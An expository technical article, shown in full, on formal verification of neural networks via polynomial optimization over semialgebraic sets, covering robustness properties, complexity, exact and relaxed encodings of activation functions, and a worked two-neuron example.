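# Polynomial optimization over semialgebraic sets as a framework for neural network verification

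## What a neural network verification problem asks

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given set. For example, the property might be that an image classifier keeps its label when someone alters the pixels slightly, or that a flight controller never gives a particular piece of advice in a given situation. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time cannot prove the property. Research groups have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. The report on the latest round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), lists thirteen tools and 3,618 problem instances.

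### The network

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Write $x_0$ for the input, a vector with $n_0$ entries. Hidden layer $i$ multiplies the vector from the previous layer by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a bias vector $b_i$, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result:

$$v_i = W_i x_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad x_i = \sigma(v_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, L.$$

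The entries of $v_i$ are the pre-activations, and each entry of $x_i$ is the value of one neuron, or unit. The output layer has no activation function, so the network as a whole computes

$$F(x_0) = W_{L+1} x_L + b_{L+1}.$$

Training sets the weights and biases. Verification comes afterwards and treats them as constants, so that only $x_0$ varies.

Four activation functions matter here. The rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \max(0, v)$, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The sign function returns $+1$ for positive $v$ and $-1$ for negative $v$ (its value at zero is a convention). The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-v})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(v) = (e^v - e^{-v})/(e^v + e^{-v})$, rises smoothly from $-1$ to 1. Sign activations occur in binary neural networks, which need little memory and suit small devices. *Verifying Properties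 of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) studies a version whose weights are all $-1$, 0 or 1.

Verification is difficult only because of $\sigma$. Without it, the layers would collapse into a single affine map, and finding the extreme outputs over a box of inputs would be trivial. A ReLU unit is active where its pre-activation is positive and inactive where it is negative, and it is a linear function in each state. If a unit's pre-activation keeps the same sign over all the allowed inputs, the verifier can replace the unit with the linear function for that state. The difficult units are the undecided ones (many papers say "unstable"), whose pre-activation can take either sign.

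### The allowed inputs and the property

A verification problem consists of a network, a set $X$ of allowed inputs, and a property that the output must have for every $x_0$ in $X$.

For image classifiers the usual concern is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a correctly classified input that makes the network misclassify it. The stock example, which Chen (2022), in *Robustness Verification of ReLU Networks using Polynomial Optimization*, reproduces, is a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon once someone has added a faint pattern of noise. To make "small" precise one fixes the original image $\bar{x}$, a radius $\varepsilon$ and a norm. The two common choices are

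$$\|x_0 - \bar{x}\|_\infty = \max_j |x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|x_0 - \bar{x}\|_2 = \Big(\sum_j (x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j)^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \varepsilon.$$

Under the maximum norm, each pixel can change independently by up to $\varepsilon$, so $X$ is a box. Under the Euclidean norm, $\varepsilon$ bounds the length of the whole perturbation vector, so $X$ is a ball. The ball lies inside the box of the same radius, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. A proof for the ball does not cover the box, because in high dimension the box's corners lie far outside the ball. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a corner is at Euclidean distance $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon = 28\varepsilon$ from the centre. Work on binary networks has mostly used the maximum norm, with exceptions such as Yang and colleagues' treatment of the Euclidean ball.

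The property is then that the network assigns the same class to every $x_0$ in $X$. This is called local robustness because it concerns one image and its surroundings. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked one small network around five arbitrarily chosen inputs. They found an adversarial input within a radius of 0.05 of the first input and proved that none exists within 0.025, but the network was robust around the second input even at a radius of 0.1. So a proof that the network is robust around one input does not show that it is equally robust around another.

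Controllers require a different kind of property. The networks in that study were 45 early prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLU units, takes as input the distance between two aircraft and their angles and speeds, and scores five possible advisories, choosing the one with the lowest score. One property directly bounds the score of "clear of conflict", which must not exceed 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Katz and colleagues proved this for 41 of the networks, but their attempts on the other four timed out.

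### The margin

Both examples turn into questions about a smallest value. Take the classifier first, and suppose that the class with the highest score wins. Let $c$ be the correct class of $\bar{x}$. The network assigns $c$ to an input $x_0$, with no tie, exactly when $F_c(x_0) > F_k(x_0)$ for every other class $k$. The difference

$$f_k(x_0) = F_c(x_0) - F_k(x_0)$$

is the margin of $c$ over $k$. Since the output layer is affine, the margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer: $f_k(x_0) = (W_{L+1,c} - W_{L+1,k})\, x_L + b_{L+1,c} - b_{L+1,k}$, where $W_{L+1,c}$ is row $c$ of the last weight matrix. Many classifiers apply a softmax to the scores at the end, to turn them into probabilities. Softmax preserves their order, so the verifier can leave it out.

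Robustness requires $f_k(x_0) > 0$ for all $x_0$ in $X$ and all $k \ne c$. The order of the two "for all"s does not matter, so one can fix a competing class and look for its worst input:

$$\text{the network is robust on } X \iff \min_{x_0 \in X} f_k(x_0) > 0 \ \text{ for every } k \ne c.$$

The minimum exists in all the cases above, because with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh the margin is continuous on a closed and bounded set, and with sign activations the last hidden layer takes only finitely many values. A ten-class problem becomes nine minimizations, and robustness fails if any of the nine minimum margins is zero or negative.

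The output bound for the controller has the same form, with one minimization. It holds exactly when the smallest value of $1500 - F_1(x_0)$ over $X$ is at least zero, where $F_1$ is the score of "clear of conflict". Some properties do not split into separate minimizations. For example, Katz and colleagues also proved, for 42 networks, that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Some other advisory must score lower at each input, but which one can vary with the input, so the quantity to bound is $\min_{x_0 \in X} \max_k \big(F_1(x_0) - F_k(x_0)\big)$.

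### Why testing and attacks cannot settle the question

Suppose someone evaluates the margin at a million points of $X$ and finds it positive each time. A single negative value would have refuted the property. The smallest value found is only an upper bound on the minimum over $X$, so the margin could still be lower, even negative, at an untested point.

The gap can be very large, because high-dimensional sets are hard to cover. If the violating inputs filled a sub-box half as wide as $X$ in each of 784 coordinates, they would occupy $2^{-784}$ of its volume, roughly $10^{-236}$, and random sampling would in practice never hit them. An attack does much better because it follows the gradient of the margin downhill. But it can stop in a local minimum, and it still returns the margin at a particular point, which is again an upper bound. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange,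 2022) groups testing and adversarial attacks together for this reason, as approaches that cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the input set, refines the most extreme outputs by optimization, and declares that the property holds if the range of outputs it finds excludes a violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Several other entrants use attacks more safely, as a first step that takes little compute and catches false properties before the computationally intensive search for a proof begins.

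A proof requires a lower bound on the margin that holds at every point of $X$. If that bound is positive, the property holds.

### Sound, complete, relaxation

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Chen uses "complete" differently, for any method whose negative answers come with a guarantee, which would make a successful attack complete. The competition's scoring suggests how much the field values soundness. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

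Both terms refer to the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, so an input very close to the decision boundary can count as a violation in real arithmetic but not in floating-point arithmetic, or the reverse.

Most sound methods use a relaxation, which replaces the set of values the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to handle. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) state in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* that if a set $\hat{Y}$ contains every output the network can produce from $X$, and all of $\hat{Y}$ is safe, then the network is safe. Minimizing a margin over a larger set can only give a smaller or equal value, so the result is a valid lower bound on the true minimum, but it may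 be negative even when that minimum is positive.

A network with two units is enough to see this. Let the single input $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$, let the hidden units be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let the margin be

$$f(x) = \tfrac{3}{2} - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The two units add up to $|x|$, so the worst-case margin is $\tfrac12$, at $x = \pm 1$, and the property holds. The crudest relaxation bounds each unit separately between 0 and 1. This gives $f \ge \tfrac32 - 2 = -\tfrac12$, which is too weak to prove the property, because the relaxation allows both units to equal 1 at once and no input achieves that. Both units are undecided on $[-1,1]$. If the verifier splits the interval at zero, one unit vanishes on each half, and the same crude bound gives $f \ge \tfrac12$ on both halves, which proves the property. Such splitting makes an incomplete method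 complete for ReLU networks, but the computation required can double with every undecided unit.

### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues gave an argument that this doubling is no accident. They considered the question whether some input of a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, which is what a search for a violation amounts to, and claimed that it is NP-complete. Their argument translates 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses, into a network. With truth values coded as 0 and 1, the expression

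$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three parts $q_1, q_2, q_3$ of a clause is true, and 0 otherwise. Adding up $n$ such clauses gives an output that reaches $n$ exactly when all of them are true.

Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim of NP-completeness but found errors in the proofs of both hardness and membership in NP. Because network inputs are real numbers, the hardness construction needs a component that keeps them near 0 or 1, but the original component also accepts an input of $\tfrac12$. The membership proof relied on guessing a violating input without bounding how many digits that input needs. Their repair is to guess the state of each ReLU unit instead, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Verifying that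 the property holds for *every* input is the complementary problem, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, accordingly lists its standard form for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete.

Unless P = NP, therefore, no sound and complete method runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network, and a sound method that runs in polynomial time must fail to prove some true properties. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so such a method cannot guarantee a close bound either. Having few inputs makes the problem easier, because a network with $n_0$ inputs and $n$ units in each of $L$ hidden layers has at most on the order of $n^{L n_0}$ linear pieces, which an algorithm can enumerate.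 Under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, however, no algorithm can do essentially better than this enumeration in the worst case.

None of this shows that trained networks are hard to verify. Each ACAS Xu network could in principle have required $2^{300}$ cases, but Reluplex settled the property about an intruder straight ahead on all 42 networks with 52,080 case splits in total, because tighter bounds kept removing undecided units. Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, adding a little noise to finely tuned weights is not guaranteed to make hard instances easy. Soltanalian also states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

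### The main families of verifiers

Satisfiability solvers such as Reluplex treat the network and the negated property as a logical formula over the real numbers and search for an input that satisfies it, splitting ReLU units into cases when necessary. Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided unit a binary variable, 0 for inactive and 1 for active, and passes the problem to a general-purpose solver. Bound propagation with branch and bound propagates linear bounds through the layers and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too weak. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, takes this approach. Semidefinite relaxation replaces the network with a convex problem over positive semidefinite matrices. Its solution gives a sound lower bound on the margin but does not by itself decide every case.

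## Writing the network and the property as polynomial constraints

The verifier writes the input set and every neuron as polynomial equations and inequalities, so finding the worst margin means minimizing a polynomial subject to those constraints. For ReLU networks, this description of the network is exact, and the semidefinite relaxations come later, when solving the minimization problem.

### Polynomial constraints and semialgebraic sets

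A polynomial constraint on variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ requires a polynomial to be nonnegative, $g(z) \ge 0$, or zero, $h(z) = 0$. The points that satisfy a finite list of such constraints form a semialgebraic set. The term also covers finite unions of these sets, and *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) calls the set defined by a single list a "basic closed semialgebraic set". A disk is semialgebraic, and so is the set of corners of a cube, which satisfy $z_j^2 = 1$ for every $j$. The graph of the sine function is not semialgebraic, because it meets the horizontal axis at infinitely many separate points and a nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots.

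A polynomial optimization problem asks for the smallest value of a polynomial $f$ on such a set:

$$\min_z \ f(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1(z) \ge 0, \dots, g_m(z) \ge 0, \quad h_1(z) = 0, \dots, h_l(z) = 0.$$

The points that satisfy all the constraints make up the feasible set $S$. If $f$ and all the constraints have degree at most two, the problem is a quadratically constrained quadratic program, or QCQP.

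For a network, the variables are the inputs and the values of the neurons. The affine maps between layers are already polynomial, so only the graph of each activation function $\sigma$, the set of pairs $(v, y)$ with $y = \sigma(v)$, still needs a polynomial description. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, distinguish exact descriptions, whose semialgebraic set equals the graph, from inexact ones, whose set only contains it. The minimum margin under these constraints equals the true one if every neuron is described exactly, and may be lower otherwise.

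### The input set

A box around $\bar{x}$ takes two linear inequalities per input coordinate, $x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j + \varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\bar{x}_j + \varepsilon - x_{0,j} \ge 0$. Yang and colleagues multiply the two together and keep only the product:

$$(\varepsilon + \bar{x}_j - x_{0,j})(\varepsilon - \bar{x}_j + x_{0,j}) = \varepsilon^2 - (x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j)^2 \ge 0.$$

This describes the same box. The two factors add up to $2\varepsilon$, which is positive, so they cannot both be zero or negative, and their product is nonnegative only when both factors are nonnegative. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the quadratic form needs 784 inequalities and the linear form needs 1,568.

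A Euclidean ball takes a single quadratic inequality, $\varepsilon^2 - \sum_j (x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j)^2 \ge 0$. Other norms raise the degree. If the norm $\big(\sum_j |x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j|^q\big)^{1/q}$ is at most $\varepsilon$, with $q$ a whole number, raising both sides to the power $q$ gives $\sum_j |x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j|^q \le \varepsilon^q$. Chen and colleagues treat this as a polynomial inequality for every $q$, but it is one only for even $q$. For odd $q$ the absolute values remain. Replacing each with a new variable $t_j$, where $t_j \ge x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j$ and $t_j \ge \bar{x}_j - x_{0,j}$, gives the polynomial inequality $\sum_j t_j^q \le \varepsilon^q$.

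The constraints of two sets, taken together, define their intersection. In their experiments with Euclidean perturbations, for instance, Yang and colleagues intersect the ball with the box $[-1,1]^{784}$, the range of the scaled pixel values.

### ReLU

A ReLU unit with pre-activation $v$ and value $y$ has an exact description with two linear inequalities and one quadratic equation:

$$y = \max(v, 0) \quad \iff \quad y \ge 0, \quad y - v \ge 0, \quad y(y - v) = 0.$$

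Suppose first that $y = \max(v, 0)$. Then $y$ is at least 0 and at least $v$, which gives the two inequalities. It also equals one of these two numbers, so one of the factors $y$ and $y - v$ is zero, which gives the equation.

Conversely, suppose that the three constraints hold. The equation gives $y = 0$ or $y = v$. If $y = 0$, the second inequality gives $v \le 0$, so $\max(v, 0) = 0 = y$. If $y = v$, the first inequality gives $v \ge 0$, so $\max(v, 0) = v = y$.

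In the plane of $v$ and $y$, the equation alone describes two crossing lines, $y = 0$ and $y = v$, and the inequalities keep half of each. Like the binary variable in a mixed-integer program, the equation restricts the unit to either its inactive or its active state. Other piecewise linear functions have similar descriptions. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero, satisfies $y \ge \alpha v$, $y \ge v$ and $(y - \alpha v)(y - v) = 0$. The derivative of ReLU also has a polynomial description, which is useful for bounding how fast a network's output can change.

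Only undecided neurons need the quadratic equation. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, begin by computing an interval that contains each pre-activation. Over a box, the pre-activation $w^\top x_0 + b$ of a first-layer neuron ranges exactly over

$$w^\top \bar{x} + b \ \pm \ \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

If this interval does not extend to both sides of zero, the verifier replaces the neuron's value with 0 or $v$, which eliminates the neuron's variable and constraints.

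### Sign

For a unit of a binary network, $y = \operatorname{sign}(v)$, Yang and colleagues use

$$y^2 - 1 = 0, \qquad y v \ge 0.$$

The equation restricts $y$ to $\pm 1$. The inequality rules out $y = -1$ when $v > 0$ and $y = 1$ when $v < 0$. When $v = 0$, the constraints allow both values, but the network produces only one.

Lower bounds stay sound despite this. Whichever value the network assigns to $\operatorname{sign}(0)$, the neuron values it computes for any allowed input satisfy all the constraints and so lie in the feasible set. The feasible set may also contain combinations of values that the network never produces, in which case the encoding is a relaxation.

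The extra combinations can still lower the minimum. In the first layer the effect is usually small, because an input with $v = 0$ normally has nearby inputs where $v$ is positive and others where it is negative, so the network already produces both signs there. Later layers receive only values of $\pm 1$ and have weights $-1$, 0 and 1, so a pre-activation can be zero over a whole region of inputs. For example, a unit that computes $\operatorname{sign}(x_{1,1} - x_{1,2})$ has $v = 0$ whenever the two earlier neurons agree, and the encoding then leaves its value free. Since the weighted sum in these layers is a whole number, $v$ can be zero only if the bias is also a whole number. One can then fix the unit's value at $v = 0$, without changing any other sign, by adding $\tfrac12$ to the bias if the network takes $\operatorname{sign}(0) = 1$ or subtracting $\tfrac12$ if it takes $\operatorname{sign}(0)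 = -1$.

Binary networks usually contain batch normalization, which rescales and shifts each pre-activation. After training it is another affine map, so Yang and colleagues leave it out of their constraints. They also give a second encoding of the sign function, which replaces $yv \ge 0$ with $(y + 1)v \ge 0$ and $(y - 1)v \ge 0$. These reduce to $v \ge 0$ for $y = 1$ and to $v \le 0$ for $y = -1$, so the feasible points are the same. A relaxation can still give different bounds for the two encodings.

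### Sigmoid and tanh

Kim, Gehret and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Positivstellensätze for Function Algebras over Ordered Fields*, point out that the sigmoid is smooth but not semialgebraic, while ReLU is semialgebraic but not smooth. No polynomial constraints describe the graph of a sigmoid or of tanh exactly. For tanh, write $E = e^{2v}$, so that $\tanh(v) = (E - 1)/(E + 1)$. A polynomial equation between $v$ and $\tanh(v)$ would turn, once one clears the denominators, into an equation

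$$c_K(v) E^K + \dots + c_1(v) E + c_0(v) = 0$$

in which each $c_k$ is a polynomial and $c_K$ is not identically zero. Divide by $E^K$ and let $v$ grow. Every term after the first tends to zero, because an exponential outgrows any polynomial, so $c_K(v)$ would have to tend to zero as well. No nonzero polynomial does that. Restricting $v$ to an interval does not help, since tanh is analytic and an equation that held on an interval would hold everywhere.

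The usual remedy is to enclose the curve in a region with polynomial boundaries. Newton and Papachristodoulou define a sector constraint for an activation function with value $\lambda$ at zero:

$$\big(y - (\alpha v + \lambda)\big)\big((\beta v + \lambda) - y\big) \ge 0.$$

It confines $y$ to the region between two lines of slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ through the point $(0, \lambda)$. The sigmoid has $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and lies between the lines of slope 0 and $\tfrac14$, which gives $(y - \tfrac12)(\tfrac14 v + \tfrac12 - y) \ge 0$. For tanh the slopes are 0 and 1, and Detailleur and colleagues add the limits $-1 \le y \le 1$:

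$$y(v - y) \ge 0, \qquad y + 1 \ge 0, \qquad 1 - y \ge 0.$$

These constraints are loose, since at $v = 2$ they allow every $y$ from 0 to 1, while $\tanh(2)$ is about 0.96. The feasible set is now an outer approximation, so the minimum over it may be lower than the true minimum.

For example, suppose the margin is $y - \tfrac12$, where $y = \tanh(v)$ and $v$ ranges over $[1, 2]$. The true minimum is $\tanh(1) - \tfrac12$, about 0.26, so the property holds. The sector constraints also allow $y = 0$, which lowers the minimum to $-\tfrac12$. More computation cannot prove the property from these constraints, because $-\tfrac12$ is the exact minimum of the encoded problem.

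A better enclosure brings the minimum back to 0.26. Since tanh is increasing, $y$ is at least $\tanh(1)$, or 0.76 rounded down, so we can add the constraint $y \ge 0.76$. Newton and Papachristodoulou obtain such intervals for every neuron by propagating interval bounds through the layers. They also replace the single sector with two that follow the bend of the curve more closely, but this doubles the number of sector constraints. They decided against adding slope constraints, which link pairs of neurons. These constraints use the fact that the slope between any two points of the tanh curve lies between 0 and 1 (for the sigmoid, between 0 and $\tfrac14$). A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, many of them in layers that are not adjacent.

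Detailleur and colleagues suggest changing the network instead. They replace softplus, $\ln(1 + e^v)$, which is a smooth relative of ReLU, with

$$y = \frac{v}{2} + \sqrt{c + \Big(\frac{v}{2}\Big)^2}, \qquad c > 0.$$

This function is the positive root of $y(y - v) = c$, so that equation and $y \ge 0$ describe it exactly. When $c = 0$, the formula and the equation reduce to those for ReLU. Their substitute for tanh is $y = cv/\sqrt{1 + (cv)^2}$, which requires one extra variable $s$ with $s \ge 0$, $s^2 = v^2 + 1/c^2$ and $ys = v$. Both functions keep the general shape and the asymptotes of the originals. The exact descriptions apply only to networks built with the new functions. Detailleur and colleagues leave approximating existing softplus and tanh networks with these functions to a later publication.

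### Equilibrium networks

Some networks have no sequence of hidden layers. An equilibrium network has a single hidden vector $z$, which it defines implicitly as the solution of a fixed-point equation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W z + U x_0 + b), \qquad F(x_0) = C z + c.$$

To evaluate the network one has to solve this equation, usually by iteration. To encode it, one only has to state it. Chen and colleagues apply the ReLU constraints to each entry of $z$:

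$$z \ge 0, \qquad z - Wz - Ux_0 - b \ge 0, \qquad z \odot (z - Wz - Ux_0 - b) = 0,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They study monotone networks, in which the symmetric part of $I - W$ has only positive eigenvalues. This condition guarantees that every input has exactly one solution $z$.

A network with one hidden neuron shows why the condition matters. The equation $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 z + x_0)$ has the unique solution $z = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$. If the weight is 2 instead of $\tfrac12$, then $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(2z + x_0)$ has two solutions, 0 and 1, at $x_0 = -1$ and none at $x_0 = 1$.

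The encoded problem needs one variable per input and one per hidden neuron. For example, Chen reports results on a network with 784 inputs and 87 hidden neurons, which needs 871 variables. An ordinary feedforward network also fits this form if one stacks all its hidden layers into $z$ and places the weight matrices below the diagonal of $W$, so that each layer depends only on the one before it. Detailleur and colleagues use the same technique to extend the encoding to recurrent equilibrium networks, which also carry an internal state from one time step to the next.

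### One variable per neuron, or one polynomial in the inputs

The encodings above give each undecided neuron its own variable, which keeps the degree at two but produces many variables. The alternative is to substitute each layer into the next until only the inputs remain, and this works if the activation functions are themselves polynomials. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks with the activation $t^d$. Take $d = 2$, a single input $x$ and the two hidden neurons

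$$y_1 = (x + 1)^2, \qquad y_2 = (y_1 - 2)^2.$$

One can keep both equations, which gives three variables and degree two, or substitute one into the other to get $y_2 = \big((x + 1)^2 - 2\big)^2$, a polynomial of degree four in $x$ alone.

A network with $L$ hidden layers and activation $t^d$ computes polynomials of degree up to $d^L$ in the inputs. Verifying robustness over a Euclidean ball then means minimizing one such polynomial, the margin, subject to one quadratic constraint. This formulation is attractive for networks with few inputs and layers. But with 784 inputs and two layers of squares, the margin has degree four and up to $\binom{788}{4}$ coefficients, about 16 billion. The formulation with a variable per neuron has only one coefficient for each weight and bias, plus those on the squared terms.

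Full substitution is impossible for ReLU, because a polynomial that is zero for all negative $v$ is zero everywhere. It is also impossible for sign, sigmoid and tanh, because they are bounded but not constant, and every bounded polynomial is constant. However, one can always substitute the affine part. For a one-layer network with $n_0$ inputs, $n_1$ hidden neurons and $n_2$ outputs, Azuma and colleagues list the inputs, pre-activations, neuron values and outputs as separate variables, $n_0 + 2n_1 + n_2$ in all. The pre-activations and outputs are affine functions of the other variables, so substitution leaves $n_0 + n_1$ variables without raising the degree.

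### The complete problem and its size

For a ReLU network, a box and a competing class $k$, the encodings combine into

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x_0, \dots, x_L} \quad & f_k = (W_{L+1,c} - W_{L+1,k})\, x_L + b_{L+1,c} - b_{L+1,k} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_i \ge 0, \quad x_i - W_i x_{i-1} - b_i \ge 0, \\
& x_i \odot (x_i - W_i x_{i-1} - b_i) = 0, \qquad i = 1, \dots, L, \\
& \varepsilon^2 - (x_{0,j} - \bar{x}_j)^2 \ge 0, \qquad j = 1, \dots, n_0.
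\end{aligned}
$$

Each input in the box determines the values of all the neurons, so the feasible points correspond one to one to the allowed inputs, and the minimum equals the smallest margin. The objective is affine and no constraint has degree above two, so the problem is a QCQP and hence a polynomial optimization problem. The sign encoding and the sector constraints also give QCQPs, though the one with sector constraints is not exact. Only the objective changes from one competing class to another.

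Properties that combine several scores may need an extra variable. For instance, the ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead requires bounding $\max_k (F_1 - F_k)$, which is not a polynomial. One introduces a variable $t$, adds the constraint $t - (F_1 - F_k) \ge 0$ for every $k$, and minimizes $t$. At the minimum, $t$ equals the largest difference.

Yang and colleagues count the size of their problem for binary networks as

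$$n = \sum_{i=0}^{L} n_i \ \text{ variables}, \qquad m = 2\sum_{i=1}^{L} n_i + n_B \ \text{ constraints},$$

where $n_i$ is the width of layer $i$ and $n_B$ is the number of polynomials that describe the input set. Each neuron contributes one equation and one inequality. Their test networks have 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs, which gives $784 + 500 + 500 = 1{,}784$ variables. The outputs add none. With a box in quadratic form, $n_B = 784$ and there are 2,784 constraints. A ReLU network of the same shape has equally many variables but three constraints per neuron, hence 3,784 constraints, before the verifier removes the neurons that are not undecided.

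### A network with two ReLU units

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has a single input $u$ in $[-1, 1]$ and two hidden neurons,

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - \tfrac12).$$

The correct class has the score $0.6 + 2y_2$ and the competing class has the score $y_1$, so the margin is

$$m = 0.6 - y_1 + 2y_2.$$

The polynomial optimization problem is to minimize $m$ over the three variables $u$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, subject to seven constraints:

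$$
\begin{aligned}
& 1 - u^2 \ge 0, \\
& y_1 \ge 0, \qquad y_1 - u \ge 0, \qquad y_1(y_1 - u) = 0, \\
& y_2 \ge 0, \qquad y_2 - u + \tfrac12 \ge 0, \qquad y_2(y_2 - u + \tfrac12) = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Both neurons are undecided, since $u$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$ and $u - \tfrac12$ over $[-\tfrac32, \tfrac12]$. Two neurons with two states each allow four combinations, but $y_2$ cannot be active while $y_1$ is inactive, as that would require $u > \tfrac12$ and $u \le 0$ together. Three cases remain:

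| Input | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Margin $m$ | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1 \le u \le 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0.6$ | $0.6$ |
| $0 \le u \le \tfrac12$ | $u$ | $0$ | $0.6 - u$ | $0.1$ at $u = \tfrac12$ |
| $\tfrac12 \le u \le 1$ | $u$ | $u - \tfrac12$ | $u - 0.4$ | $0.1$ at $u = \tfrac12$ |

The true minimum is 0.1, at $u = \tfrac12$, $y_1 = \tfrac12$ and $y_2 = 0$, so the property holds. Bounding each neuron separately would not prove it, because $y_1 \le 1$ and $y_2 \ge 0$ give only $m \ge -0.4$.

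### Errors in the encoding

Omitting a constraint relaxes the problem, so the bounds remain valid but may be weaker. Without $y_2 - u + \tfrac12 \ge 0$ in the example, $y_2$ can be zero at $u = 1$, and the minimum falls from 0.1 to $-0.4$. Without $y_1(y_1 - u) = 0$, $y_1$ has no upper bound and the margin has no lower bound. Omitting the corresponding equation for $y_2$ does not change the minimum, because $m$ increases with $y_2$, so minimizing $m$ already sets $y_2$ to the larger of 0 and $u - \tfrac12$.

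A wrong constraint is much more dangerous, because it can exclude inputs or neuron values that occur. Suppose someone enters the bias of the second neuron with the wrong sign, so that the constraints describe $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + \tfrac12)$. The encoded minimum is then 0.6 instead of 0.1. If the constant in the margin were 0.4 rather than 0.6, the property would be false, with a margin of $-0.1$ at $u = \tfrac12$, but the faulty encoding would have a minimum of 0.4 and would certify it. Every algebraic step of the proof could be correct, because the error is in the constraints, which describe a different network.

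Mistakes in the input set have the same effect. Yang and colleagues scale pixel values to $[-1, 1]$, so a change of $\delta$ on the original 0 to 255 scale corresponds to a radius $\varepsilon = \delta/127.5$. Dividing by 255 instead, which is right for pixels scaled to $[0, 1]$, would mean verifying a box half as wide as intended.

A simple way to find many wrong constraints is to run the network on many allowed inputs, substitute the inputs and neuron values into the constraints, and look for violations beyond rounding error. In the example with the wrong bias, the input $u = 0$ is enough to reveal the error, because the network gives $y_2 = 0$ but the faulty constraints require $y_2 \ge \tfrac12$. The test cannot prove that an encoding is correct, since a constraint might exclude only runs that the sample misses. It also cannot reveal a missing constraint, because omitting a constraint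 never makes a true run violate the others.

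## The global minimum as the largest lower bound

The encoding gives the verifier a polynomial $f$, usually the margin, and a feasible set $S$. To certify the property, the verifier needs a positive lower bound on $f$ over $S$. The global minimum of $f$ over $S$ is the largest lower bound, so minimizing $f$ and looking for the best provable lower bound are the same problem.

### The identity and its proof

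Write $z$ for the full list of variables, inputs and neuron values together. Then

$$\tau = \min\{f(z) : z \in S\} = \max\{\lambda \in \mathbb{R} : f(z) - \lambda \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } z \in S\}.$$

A number $\lambda$ is valid if $f - \lambda$ is nonnegative on $S$. *Four Lectures on Polynomial Optimization for Control* (Warrington, 2019) describes the right-hand side as the largest number one can subtract from $f$ without making it negative anywhere on $S$.

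For the proof, let $z^*$ be a point of $S$ where $f$ takes its smallest value $\tau$. Every $z$ in $S$ satisfies $f(z) \ge \tau$, so $\tau$ is valid. If $\lambda$ is valid, then $f(z^*) - \lambda \ge 0$, so $\lambda \le \tau$. Therefore $\tau$ is the largest valid number.

In the running example, the margin $m = 0.6 - y_1 + 2y_2$ has the minimum 0.1 at $u = \tfrac12$:

| $\lambda$ | Smallest value of $m - \lambda$ | Inputs with $m < \lambda$ | Meaning |
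|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.4$ | $0.5$ | none | valid, but too weak to prove the property |
| $0.05$ | $0.05$ | none | valid, and proves the property |
| $0.1$ | $0$ | none | valid, and the largest such number |
| $0.2$ | $-0.1$ | $0.4 < u < 0.6$ | not valid |

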